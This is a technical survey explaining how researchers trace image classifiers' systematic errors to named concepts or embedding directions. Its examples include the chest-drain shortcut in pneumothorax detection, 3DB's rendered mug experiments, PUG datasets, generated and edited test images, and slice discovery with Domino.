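# Tracing the Errors of Image Classifiers to Named Concepts and Latent Directions

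## What it means to trace a classifier's errors to a concept

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "mug", "teapot" or "hammer". Developers train it by adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels on a large set of pictures. They then test it on a held-out validation set, which contains pictures not used in training, because a network can memorise its training pictures and learn little that applies to new ones. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pictures labelled correctly.

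A classifier can be highly accurate and still fail repeatedly on one recognisable kind of picture. Researchers who trace errors try to find such pictures and describe what they have in common, either in words ("mugs whose interior is visible") or as a direction in the space where the network represents images.

### Embeddings, hyperplanes and directions

Before it assigns a label, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, typically several hundred or a few thousand. This list, called the image's embedding, can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and similar images tend to lie close together. A joint image-text embedding places images and phrases in the same space. The best-known example is CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network trained together on captioned images so that each image lands near its own caption and away from the captions of others.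 Researchers can therefore find a region of the space by looking at images and then look up which phrases lie nearby.

A linear classifier is the simplest way to divide such a space in two. It computes the score *w · z + b* for an embedding *z*, using weights *w* and an offset *b* learned from training examples, and outputs "yes" when the score is positive. The points with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary called the separating hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The vector *w* is perpendicular to this boundary and is called its normal vector. Moving an embedding along *w* raises the score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction.

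The meaning of the normal vector depends on which two groups of images the linear classifier learned to separate. If one group shows stripes and the other does not, the vector is a concept vector for stripes. If the network under test gets one group right and the other wrong, the vector is a failure direction, along which images become harder for that network to classify.

### A failure behind a good average

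Suppose a validation set holds 1,000 photos of mugs, and a classifier gets 95% of the 900 ordinary ones right but only 60% of the 100 that show the mug's interior. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but the interior photos, a tenth of the set, account for 40 of its 85 errors. Even if it got every interior photo wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 85.5%. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) found a similar weakness using rendered images: a standard classifier recognised a coffee mug less often when the mug's interior was in view.

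The 100 photos are an error slice, a set of images that share a describable property and on which the classifier does markedly worse than elsewhere. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, put this into a formula. Let *f* be the classifier, *D* all images of one class, and Φ the images in *D* that match a description. The performance gap is

Gap(*f*, Φ) = accuracy of *f* on *D* − accuracy of *f* on Φ.

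The description counts as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold τ. For the mugs, the gap is 91.5 − 60 = 31.5 percentage points, which exceeds a threshold of, say, 20. "The model underperforms on mugs whose interior is visible" is a failure hypothesis, which anyone can test by collecting new photos that fit the description.

Some definitions compare the slice with the remaining images instead of the whole class. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) does this, and *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) likewise compares error rates with and without an attribute inside one class. By that measure, the gap for the mugs is 35 points. If the slice makes up a share *p* of the class, the gap against the whole class is (1 − *p*) times the gap against the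 rest, which is 0.9 × 35 for the mugs. The choice hardly matters for a small slice, but when a weakness covers most of a class, the gap against the class average is close to zero.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires a slice to have both low accuracy and coherence, the degree to which its images share one describable property. Coherence is needed because a random handful of misclassified photos has an accuracy of zero but may have nothing else in common. How large an accuracy gap must be to matter depends on the application. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a classifier that seems to struggle with racing cars, which would matter a lot to a Formula 1 broadcaster.

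### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The standard real example comes from radiology. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were on X-rays without a drain. The radiologist then labelled which collapsed-lung X-rays in the test set showed a drain, and the team scored the network separately on those with and without one.

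The measure was the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen film with the disease above a randomly chosen film without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the higher score had more weight in the overall AUC.

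Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a network that relies on drains does best on patients who have already been treated and worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed collapse can be fatal. The held-out test set did not expose this problem, because most of its patients with collapsed lungs had drains too.

The problem persists in newer networks. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad image collections, by training a linear classifier on each one's embeddings. Among the smallest quarter of collapsed lungs, 77% came with a chest tube, compared with 11% of the films without a collapse. Two of the medical models, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP, caught 97% and 96% of these small collapses when a tube was present. Without a tube, all eight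 models did no better than guessing. Retraining the networks themselves helped only partly. MedImageInsight then caught 72% of the small collapses without a tube.

A smaller gap is harder to interpret. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a CLIP-style model for medical images and measured an AUC of 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without. But each group contains both diseased and disease-free films, and drains can't help to tell them apart when every film in the group has one or none does. A network that relied on drains alone would therefore score near 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. Some of the drain labels were also wrong. Another network had supplied them for films without a collapsed lung, and when the team inspected five images, three marked "no drain" contained one.

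### Why error slices arise

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed the slices that earlier studies had reported and grouped them by three common causes: rare subtypes, spurious correlations, and wrong labels.

A network may learn a rare subtype badly because it has few training examples of it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a hip fracture detector that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical hip fractures, which made up 13% of the cases. Rare subtypes are not always harder to detect, though. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, films with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal films but were the easiest to detect, presumably because metal is hard to overlook. The team therefore lists subtle visual signs as a separate cause of poor performance.

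A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. The chest drain is the standard example. The classifier makes more errors on the slice of images where the link does not hold.

Wrong labels can concentrate in one kind of image. When a radiologist found degenerative joint disease on films from MURA, the original labels had marked only 60% of those films as abnormal, and the AUC for that group was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. A network trained on such labels learns wrong answers, and if the test set also contains them, some of its correct answers are counted as errors. ChestX-ray14 has this weakness because its labels were extracted automatically from radiology reports. For this reason, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which reports failures on particular findings,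 repeats its main result on X-rays where a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung.

Each cause requires a different repair (more images of the rare subtype, images that break the correlation, or corrected labels), but low accuracy alone does not identify the cause.

### Three claims in one word

The claim that a classifier's errors are due to a particular concept or direction is an attribution. The term "attribution" conflates three claims that need different evidence.

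One claim is that errors are more common where the concept is present, which we can settle by counting. In the mug example, the error rate is 40% when the interior is visible and 5% when it isn't. But counting can't separate properties that occur together. Photos that show the interior are also taken from above, and many of them will show coffee.

A stronger claim is that the concept causes the errors, so that changing the concept alone would change how often the classifier fails. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can differ from the first claim, which concerns only frequency. Earlier work had found that collapsed-lung detectors perform differently on men and women, but nobody had explained why. Olesen's team noticed that chest drains were unevenly distributed. Among patients without a collapsed lung in one dataset, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women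 had a drain. The performance difference between the sexes was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains, but not after the team equalised the share of drains. This suggests that sex was associated with the errors but was largely not their cause. Some doubt remains, because a difference can be too small to detect without being zero, and the best and worst slices also differed in the patients' other illnesses.

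The third claim is that the network represents the concept internally and uses it to reach its answer. A network may represent a concept without using it. For example, a linear classifier may be able to read "interior visible" off the embedding even though the network's final layers don't use that information. A concept may also cause errors without being represented, as when glare wipes out detail that the network needed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that most methods for explaining error slices take their words from a separate language or image-text model, so the explanation has no direct tie to how the classifier decides. Its own method works on networks that first predict named concepts and then compute the label from those predictions.

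In the drain example, even the concept depends on which claim is made. Errors are frequent on films without a drain, but the network appears to use the drain itself.

### What a heatmap leaves open

The most familiar tool for explaining a classifier is the heatmap, or saliency map. A basic heatmap shows how strongly the score for a class would respond to a small change in each pixel of one picture. The literature on heatmaps also calls this "attribution", in the narrower sense of assigning importance to pixels. A heatmap that highlights a chest drain is a good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the drain, but it does not show how often the classifier fails on pictures without one.

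Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) that each saliency map explains only one picture, so a person has to look through many maps to reach a conclusion about a class. Maps for two pictures of the same class may also contradict each other. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues make the same complaint in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) about using maps to search for biases across a dataset. Someone who already has a theory can easily find a few maps that fit it.

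Heatmaps also don't show what the network recognised in the bright region. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three faces that a network sorted into three age groups. All three heatmaps highlight the eyes, but a closer analysis suggested that the network had used large irises to classify the child, eyebrows and the visible white of the eye to classify the young adult, and wrinkles to classify the oldest face.

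### Four approaches and three disputes

Four families of methods address the question at the level of the whole class or dataset:

- Controlled test images are rendered or generated pictures in which one factor varies while the rest stays as constant as possible, as in 3DB.
- Methods that group real errors, such as Domino, cluster held-out images by their embeddings and the classifier's mistakes, and then look for a description of each cluster.
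- The failure-direction method of Jain and colleagues trains one linear classifier per class to separate right answers from wrong ones, and finds captions that line up with its normal vector.
- Methods that work with concepts inside the model learn concept vectors from example images and measure how predictions respond to them; conceptual counterfactuals, for instance, look for the concepts whose addition or removal would correct a given mistake.

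Users of these methods disagree about whether a reported weakness is real. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors could return only the misclassified 10%. Because these pictures all show zebras with people, a reader would conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

They also disagree about whether the named concept causes the errors or merely accompanies them, as sex did in the X-ray data.

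The last dispute is over whether repairing a classifier requires naming the concept behind its errors. A team that has a name for the concept can collect or generate the missing images, but a wrong name can waste that effort or, as Johnson and colleagues warn, make the model worse on other groups. Other training methods skip naming and give more weight to examples that the network got wrong early in training. Researchers usually compare such repairs by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst.

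## The case for controlled test images

Researchers who favour controlled test images apply the logic of a laboratory experiment. If changing one factor alone changes the classifier's answers, that factor must be the cause. Photographs seldom allow such a test, because two photos taken from different angles usually differ in light, background and object as well. A graphics program can produce two pictures that differ only in angle.

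*PUG* (2023), which introduced a family of rendered datasets, gives the example of a classifier that recognises a 3D elephant on a road but fails on the same elephant in a museum. The animal is identical in both pictures, so the change of background must have caused the failure. Rendering also removes the need to label pictures by hand, because whoever sets up the scene knows what is in it, and a rare scene takes no more work to produce than a common one.

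### How 3DB works

3DB, the framework of Leclerc and colleagues, turns this reasoning into a routine. It runs on Blender, a 3D graphics program, and a test has five steps:

1. The user collects 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise, along with environments to put them in. An environment can be a panoramic photo that supplies both the background and the light falling on the object.
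2. The user chooses the factors to vary, which 3DB calls controls. Some controls change the scene before rendering, such as the object's pose, its texture or the camera's distance. Others alter the finished picture, for instance by blurring it.
3. The user picks a search policy, which decides the combinations of settings that 3DB will render. The simplest policy, grid search, goes through every combination of the listed values.
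4. The user loads the classifier.
5. 3DB renders the scenes, runs the classifier on them, logs each answer with the exact settings of its scene, and displays the results on a dashboard.

In 3DB, a central program distributes the settings to many machines, each of which renders its scenes and classifies them. Rendering a complex image could take 15 seconds, but with enough machines 3DB reached about 100 images per second. On the dashboard, a user can put two controls on the axes of a grid, fix a third with a slider and average over the rest. This separates the effect of one factor from the effects of others that varied in the same run.

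### Backgrounds, textures and angles

Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to test a ResNet-18, a small standard network with 18 layers. The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photos sorted into 1,000 classes, and labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photos correctly. The team collected 3D models for 16 of the classes.

They first rendered all the objects in 20 environments, at random poses and sizes. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. Accuracy depended on the background far more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

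Next they rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier did best in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities. This is odd if the classifier relies on context, since mugs are usually indoors. The team suspected clutter, so they measured the complexity of each background with an edge detector. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. The classifier's second most common answer was "birdhouse" in front of a pond and "traffic light" on a sidewalk, although neither scene contained the object named.

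The classifier was generally very good at recognising the orange at a zoom factor of two, but the same zoom made it fail in one sunlit mountain scene. Varying zoom and background together exposed this failure. Someone who tested zoom against a single background, and then backgrounds at a single zoom, could easily have missed it.

The texture study repeated in three dimensions an earlier finding by Geirhos and colleagues. They had blended pairs of photos so that one object's shape carried another's texture, and found that networks mostly classified the images by texture, while people went by shape. Leclerc's team wrapped eight objects in seven animal skins, which gave 56 combinations, such as a teapot with zebra stripes. Among pictures the classifier had got right with the original texture, every skin cut accuracy by 90 to 95%. Its answers usually matched the skin. The pitcher was an exception,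 as the classifier's most common answer for it was "vase" across all the skins. The team guesses that vases in the training photos have so many different textures that the network had to learn their shape.

3DB can record which part of an object's surface each pixel shows. To study the effect of viewing angle, the team used these records to color each patch of an object by the classifier's accuracy on the renderings in which that patch was visible. This is how they found that the classifier's accuracy on the mug drops when the mug's interior is in view.

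### A test of what is in the mug

That drop could come from the camera angle or from the interior itself. The team looked through ImageNet and noticed that mugs photographed in use usually contain coffee. They suspected that the classifier relied on the coffee to recognise the mug.

3DB had no control for liquids, so the researchers wrote one that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. They restricted the search to camera positions that showed the mug's interior, and rendered the different mixtures from each position. Since the mug, room and camera position stayed the same across mixtures, any change in the classifier's answer had to come from the liquid.

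The classifier predicted the same label for every liquid at only 20.7% of the camera positions. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. As the share of water or milk grew, its predictions shifted towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". One person went from the first idea to this result in less than a day.

This controlled test is persuasive because the team drew a hypothesis from an observation, built a control to test it, and could have been proved wrong. They established that the contents of the mug influence the answer, but not how much of the original drop comes from the contents and how much from the angle. Separating the two would require comparing accuracy on a mug of coffee seen from above with accuracy on the same mug seen from the side.

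### Renderings that the classifier barely recognised

Before these studies, the team rendered every object in an easy pose on a plain white background, to make sure that the classifier could recognise it at all. For most objects it could. These are six of the sixteen, with the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet's own photos of the same class:

| Object | Plain renderings | ImageNet photos |
|---|---|---|
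| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |

The bowl and the mug are a problem. The classifier recognises most photographed bowls but hardly any plain rendered ones, so something about this 3D bowl or its rendering already causes errors before any control is applied. The mug, which is used in two of the most detailed studies, has the lowest score of the six.

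This problem affects some studies more than others. In the background study, clutter seems to be an incomplete explanation. The mug scored 13.4% on plain white, the least cluttered background possible, so a lack of clutter was not enough to make it recognisable. The texture study is safer because it counted only pictures that the classifier had first got right. This selection guarantees some drop in accuracy, since any change will make the classifier get a few borderline pictures wrong, but it can't explain a drop of 90% or more.

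The liquid study is the hardest to judge. It measured how often the classifier's answer changed, which a low starting accuracy does not directly affect. But if a classifier gives "mug", "cup" and "bucket" similar scores, a small change to the image is enough to change its answer, and a different tablecloth might have had the same effect. The figure of 20.7% may therefore exaggerate how much the contents matter for a mug that the classifier recognises easily. The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number, because random changes would not favour "coffee mug" when there is coffee in it.

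Each class also had only one or a few 3D models, so a finding about one rendered mug may not hold for mugs in general.

### From the screen to a real room

Failures that occur only in simulation are of little interest, so Leclerc and colleagues checked their renderings against photographs. They furnished a studio and built a 3D copy of it, matching the geometry, materials and lighting. They used 3DB to vary the position and orientation of objects that they owned both physically and as 3D models. For each object, they picked five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated every scene in the real studio and photographed it with a phone, using an app that laid a translucent copy of the rendering over the camera view to help them line up the object.

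The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photo, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. This is well above the agreement of about 50% expected if the two results were unrelated. That baseline holds however accurate the classifier was on the photos, because it was right on half of the chosen renderings. The results agreed more often for objects of simple, non-metallic material, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill, probably because shiny metal is harder to render.

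The check covered less than the studies it supports. It tested only position and orientation, in one room that the team had carefully copied. Nobody photographed a real teapot with a zebra skin or a real mug of milk from the matching angles, so the evidence that simulated failures also occur in real photographs is strongest for viewpoint.

It could also only reveal rendered failures that do not happen in reality, so it would miss a real failure that nobody had rendered. A search policy only explores combinations of the controls that a user has supplied. The effect of the liquid was found because somebody looked at photos of mugs and thought of coffee. A hand around the mug or steam on the lens will stay untested until somebody thinks of that too. Renderings also cannot show how often a condition occurs in use, which determines how much a weakness matters.

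### Rendering on a larger scale

The PUG datasets use Unreal Engine, which powers many video games, to make renderings more realistic. PUG: Animals contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. PUG: ImageNet has more objects, 724 from 151 ImageNet classes, but varies one factor at a time. It therefore needs only 88,328 images, but it cannot reveal interactions like the one between zoom and background.

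Among the networks tested on PUG: ImageNet, accuracy on photos had no statistically significant relationship to accuracy on renderings. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet labelled 84.3% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly, and another design, called Swin, labelled 83.6% correctly. When the background of the rendered objects varied, the first network got 26.6% right and Swin got 42.0%. Changes in lighting were the hardest, and even the best network got only 19.1% of those images right.

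The same caution applies to these low figures as to 3DB's mug. *PUG*'s main comparison sets them beside accuracy on photographs, without a score for the same objects rendered under normal conditions. Part of each drop may therefore come from the switch from photographs to renderings. Swin may lead because it handles new backgrounds better, or only because it handles renderings better.

Pairs of renderings, unlike photographs, also let researchers test whether a factor corresponds to one direction in an embedding. The PUG team subtracted the embedding of an animal on one background from the embedding of the same animal on another. They repeated this with other animals and measured the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over nine joint image-text models, the similarity was 0.78 for changes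 of background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. Changing the background thus moves most image embeddings in roughly the same direction, while changing the size moves them in different directions. The team also compared the change in each image's embedding with the change in its caption's embedding. That similarity was 0.22 for background and 0.04 for size, so the direction derived from a phrase can differ greatly from the direction in which the image embeddings move.

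### Image generators as a cheaper substitute

Every rendered test needs a 3D model. The 3DB team made some of its models by buying objects, scanning them in 3D and adjusting the textures by hand. A text-to-image generator is a network that makes a picture from a phrase alone, but it gives the tester less control. The PUG team points out that generators fairly often ignore part of the prompt, whereas a renderer puts exactly what the settings specify into the scene. Anyone who tests a classifier with generated pictures must therefore also check that the pictures match their prompts.

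Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used a generator to look for failures without deciding in advance what to vary. For a class *y*, such as "fly", they searched for a description *z* for which

P(classifier wrong | *z*, *y*) > P(classifier wrong | *y*).

They first generated a very large number of pictures from a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and kept those that the classifier got badly wrong. A captioning model described these pictures in a few short sentences. The team then used each description as a new prompt and measured the failure rate again. If the rate was higher than with the plain prompt, the description was a confirmed failure hypothesis, at least for generated pictures. Finally, they tested each sentence separately to find the shortest wording that still raised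 the failure rate.

With the plain prompt, a ResNet-50 (a larger relative of the ResNet-18) failed on 0.48% of the flies and classified 0.0014% of them as bees. When the prompt put the fly on a flower, the network failed on 4.11% and classified 0.72% as bees, about 500 times as many. Crayfish in a net were classified as "chainlink fence" in 1.73% of cases, compared with 0.00047% for crayfish in general. These ratios are large because the starting rates are tiny. Even with the flower, the network mistook fewer than one fly in a hundred for a bee, so it is still good at detecting flies.

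When asked for an insect on a flower, the generator may have drawn a bee. In one of several checks for this kind of mistake, Wiles and colleagues looked at 2,000 pictures from plain prompts and found that 3.95% did not show the requested class and 1.45% showed something from a different family of objects. Those rates are higher than many of the failure rates in question, and the pictures at issue came from more complicated prompts. One prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced the lemon but no visible saltshaker.

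The better check used images from other sources. In images from a different generator, DALL-E 2, the classifier mistook nine of 30 flies on flowers for bees, but none of 30 plain flies. In real photos from Google Image Search, it mistook two of 30 flies on flowers for bees, and again none of the plain flies. This suggests a real but modest weakness. A wider check of 36 further pairs of labels gave less support. The suspected confusion appeared in real photos for six pairs. For example, the classifier took flying robins for hummingbirds 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. For the other 30 pairs, the confusion never occurred with either search wording. The team suggests that about a hundred photos per search are too few to catch a rare error, which is plausible but leaves most of those hypotheses unconfirmed outside the generator.

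Generated pictures also differ from photos in how hard they are to classify. The ResNet-50 failed on 8% of ImageNet's real test photos of flies, many times its rate on the generated ones. The opposite was true of 3DB's mug, which was harder to recognise as a rendering than in photos. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the generator draws typical, conservative pictures. It also has biases, such as making 9% of its crayfish blue, a colour that perhaps one real crayfish in 10,000 has. A search that relies on such a generator will mostly test the kinds of pictures the generator tends to produce.

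### The empty plates

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, to generate images from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". An ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the results, which misleadingly suggested that grass made the classifier much worse at recognising plates.

But the plates in the pictures were almost all empty, and ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, so the prompt had changed two things at once. To separate them, Vendrow and colleagues needed a generator that produced plates like ImageNet's, and they built one using Textual Inversion. They left the generator's weights unchanged and invented a new word for each class. The generator takes in each word as a list of numbers, so they adjusted the new word's numbers until the generator reproduced ImageNet's training photos of that class as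 closely as possible. The new word could then be used in a normal prompt, such as "a photo of a [new word] in the grass".

With these better-matched plates, accuracy was 90% in ordinary settings and 75% in the grass, but 6% for empty plates. The errors came mainly from the missing food, and the grass played a small part. To confirm this, the team also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass.

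To check that each picture showed what they had asked for, they measured how close its CLIP embedding was to those of two phrases, one naming the object and one naming the condition, and discarded pictures that fell short on either. They set the object threshold at a level that a fifth of ImageNet's validation photos of the class would miss, and set the condition threshold by eye. Crowd workers then looked at grids of 48 pictures and marked those that showed the object or the condition. They marked a larger share of the generated pictures than of pictures from the Bing search engine, and the filter raised that share further. But the filter may also make the test easier than reality, because the pictures that score low with CLIP may be the ones a classifier is likely to misclassify.

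The plate example shows that a generated picture can pass inspection and still mislead. Each picture did show a plate in the grass, but generating the pictures also introduced a second change that nobody had asked for. That change is visible only by comparing the generated set with the classifier's training data.

### Editing real photographs

Another way to change one element of an image while keeping the rest fixed is to edit a real photo. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used one model to caption a test photo and a second to change a single element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, from a photo to a painting). An image editor built on Stable Diffusion then altered the photo to match the new caption. In one case, the editor changed the huskies pulling a sled into schnauzers, and a ResNet-50 no longer recognised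 a dog sled.

They tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes known to tempt networks into relying on context. As a control, they passed each photo through the editor without changing its caption. The table gives the share of images that each classifier labelled correctly:

| Classifier | Original photos | Passed through the editor, unchanged | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
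| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNext | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

The control shows that the editor's general effect on the pictures barely reduces the classifier's performance, so the drops in the last column come from the specific edits. The 3DB and PUG studies would have benefited from a similar control.

It is less certain that the drops in accuracy come from the edits as intended. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited pictures, with average scores of 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for how well the picture matched the intended edit. They judged the original label still plausible for 95% of the pictures. If the other 5% are mislabeled, a perfect classifier would lose five points on this test, and the four classifiers lost between 4.2 and 8.0. The sample is small, so the true share could be higher or lower, but wrong labels may account for a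 good part of the drop. Background edits changed the classifiers' confidence the most, but they were also the least reliable. Raters scored them lowest, at 3.3, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region.

Prabhu and colleagues found other unrequested changes. When they used the editor to turn a woman into a lifeguard, it also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender.

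Later projects use other models for more of the checking. *SafeFix* (2025), which generates images for retraining, uses vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures in words) to check whether each picture has the requested attribute and still shows the labelled object. It keeps the picture only if every answer is yes. This reduces human work, but it fails wherever the checking model fails on the same concepts as the generator. *AMVICC* (2026) tests whether the two kinds of system share such failures by turning visual questions known to be difficult for vision-language models into prompts for image generators. Human annotators then judge whether each picture shows the concept.

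### Designed experiments

Testing every combination of factors soon requires a large number of images. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes using fractional factorial design, a statistical method, to choose a balanced subset of combinations to render. For five factors with two settings each, eight images can replace the full 32. Eight are enough to tell the effects of the five factors apart, but not to separate each effect from every interaction between two other factors.

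Sarkar then measures each factor's effect with an analysis of variance. The loss is a number that says how wrong the classifier was on an image. For each factor, the method computes

*F* = variation in loss between the factor's settings ÷ variation in loss within each setting,

with both kinds of variation averaged in a standard way. If *F* is close to 1, the factor makes no visible difference. If a factor that should be irrelevant has an *F* well above 1, the classifier may be using it as a shortcut.

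To test the method, Sarkar deliberately introduced two faults into a classifier of simple shapes. During training, each shape appeared only at certain horizontal positions, and all shapes appeared only in a narrow range of orientations. The analysis of 5,000 test images detected both faults, with an *F* of 45.9 for orientation but only 2.1 for horizontal position. Size, which Sarkar had not manipulated, had a higher *F* than horizontal position, at 5.8, and should also have counted as a shortcut by Sarkar's own rule.

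The planted shortcut scores low because, in the balanced test set, each position suits one shape and misleads the classifier about the others, so the average loss is about the same at every position. The errors depend on the combination of shape and position, which a method that examines one factor at a time largely averages out. Sarkar acknowledges that strong interactions may need a fuller analysis. Many spurious correlations are of this kind. Grass, for example, makes recognition harder only for objects that the classifier has learned to expect elsewhere.

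In a further experiment relevant to the empty plates, Sarkar built a faulty generator in which changing the drawing style also changed the size of the object. Compared with a clean version, the *F* for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the *F* for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, so the analysis can in principle detect when a generator changes two things at once. However, interpreting the result requires a clean generator for comparison, which users of Stable Diffusion do not have, and Sarkar has not yet tried the method on pictures from generators of that kind.

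### Tests of vision-language models

Researchers now use the same approach to test models that do much more than assign labels. An early example is PUG: SPAR, which raises the difficulty in steps. A model first has to recognise the background, then one animal, then the animal's position, then two animals together. If it fails on the position, the earlier steps show whether it had recognised the animal. Ten image-text models of the time scored between 47% and 52% when choosing between a caption that placed the animal on the left and one that placed it on the right, where guessing gives 50%.

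Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025), in *BYO-Eval*, compare their method to an eye test. They render chess and poker scenes in Blender and gradually increase one source of difficulty, such as the number of pieces or the amount of blur. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from early 2025, counted up to five chess pieces very accurately. It tended to overcount larger numbers of pieces slightly, and it undercounted playing cards by a wide margin. When asked where a piece stood on a board of four rows and four columns, Meta's LLaMA-4-Scout kept naming rows and columns that did not exist, probably because it answered as if the board were a normal one with eight of each. An average score would have hidden this error, whereas the controlled scenes make its cause easy to guess.

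To test whether rendered images can substitute for real ones, Arnould and colleagues compared models' answers on both kinds in a sample of 80 images. The correlation was above 0.9 for six of the eight models. This check is weaker than 3DB's matched photographs, because a model that counts roughly correctly will give higher numbers for scenes with more objects, whether real or rendered. That alone produces a high correlation, even if the model makes different errors on real and rendered images.

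3DB found that a ResNet-18 was sensitive to viewpoint, and stronger networks are too. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that the performance of recent networks such as DINOv3 and SigLIP2 typically declines as the camera moves away from the reference views. DINOv3 was generally the best of those tested, but at the most extreme angles it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands.

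Researchers have also begun to automate the choice of what to test. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that people who look for weaknesses by hand focus on salient objects and overlook subtle details. Their system uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find questions that a given model gets wrong, and it moves on to finer details and new combinations of skills as it improves. Nobody has to think of a test case such as coffee in a mug in advance. But the system searches within a given distribution of images, so it will miss failures that occur only in unusual scenes unless the distribution includes such scenes.

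## The case for grouping real errors

Anyone who builds a controlled test has to choose in advance which factors to vary, and researchers who start from real errors argue that no list of factors can be complete. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) point out that a vision model could do badly on a particular age group, pose, background or kind of lighting, and that developers can't anticipate every case. Extra labels describing each image would help, but Plumb and colleagues note that developers would have to anticipate which labels to collect. The alternative is to run the classifier on real images and look for what its mistakes have in common.

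Grouping errors by eye is hard. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to pick out the cars among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos. It had an AUC of 0.998 and made 155 errors. The team displays all 155, and a pattern is difficult to see. Several are photos of cars that ImageNet labels as something else. Domino, the team's method, picked out a group of 15 photos, mostly of cars that the classifier had missed. The phrases it matched to them suggested views from inside a car. Other groups showed racing cars, police vehicles and vintage trucks. The photos in one other group seemed to have nothing in common.

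### Embed, group, describe

Methods of this kind turn each validation image into an embedding, look for regions of the embedding space where the classifier does badly, and describe the images in each region. In the early methods, a person looked at the images and wrote the description.

The recipe only works if images that fail for the same reason lie near one another. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect this. A network's answer depends only on the embedding that reaches its last layer. If collapsed lungs with and without drains had the same distribution of embeddings, the network would make errors equally often on both. Since it doesn't, the two groups must be separable to some degree, and the larger the accuracy gap, the more separable they are. The argument is sound, but it covers only the network's own embedding, and it doesn't guarantee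 that the failures form a compact cluster or that a person could say what they share.

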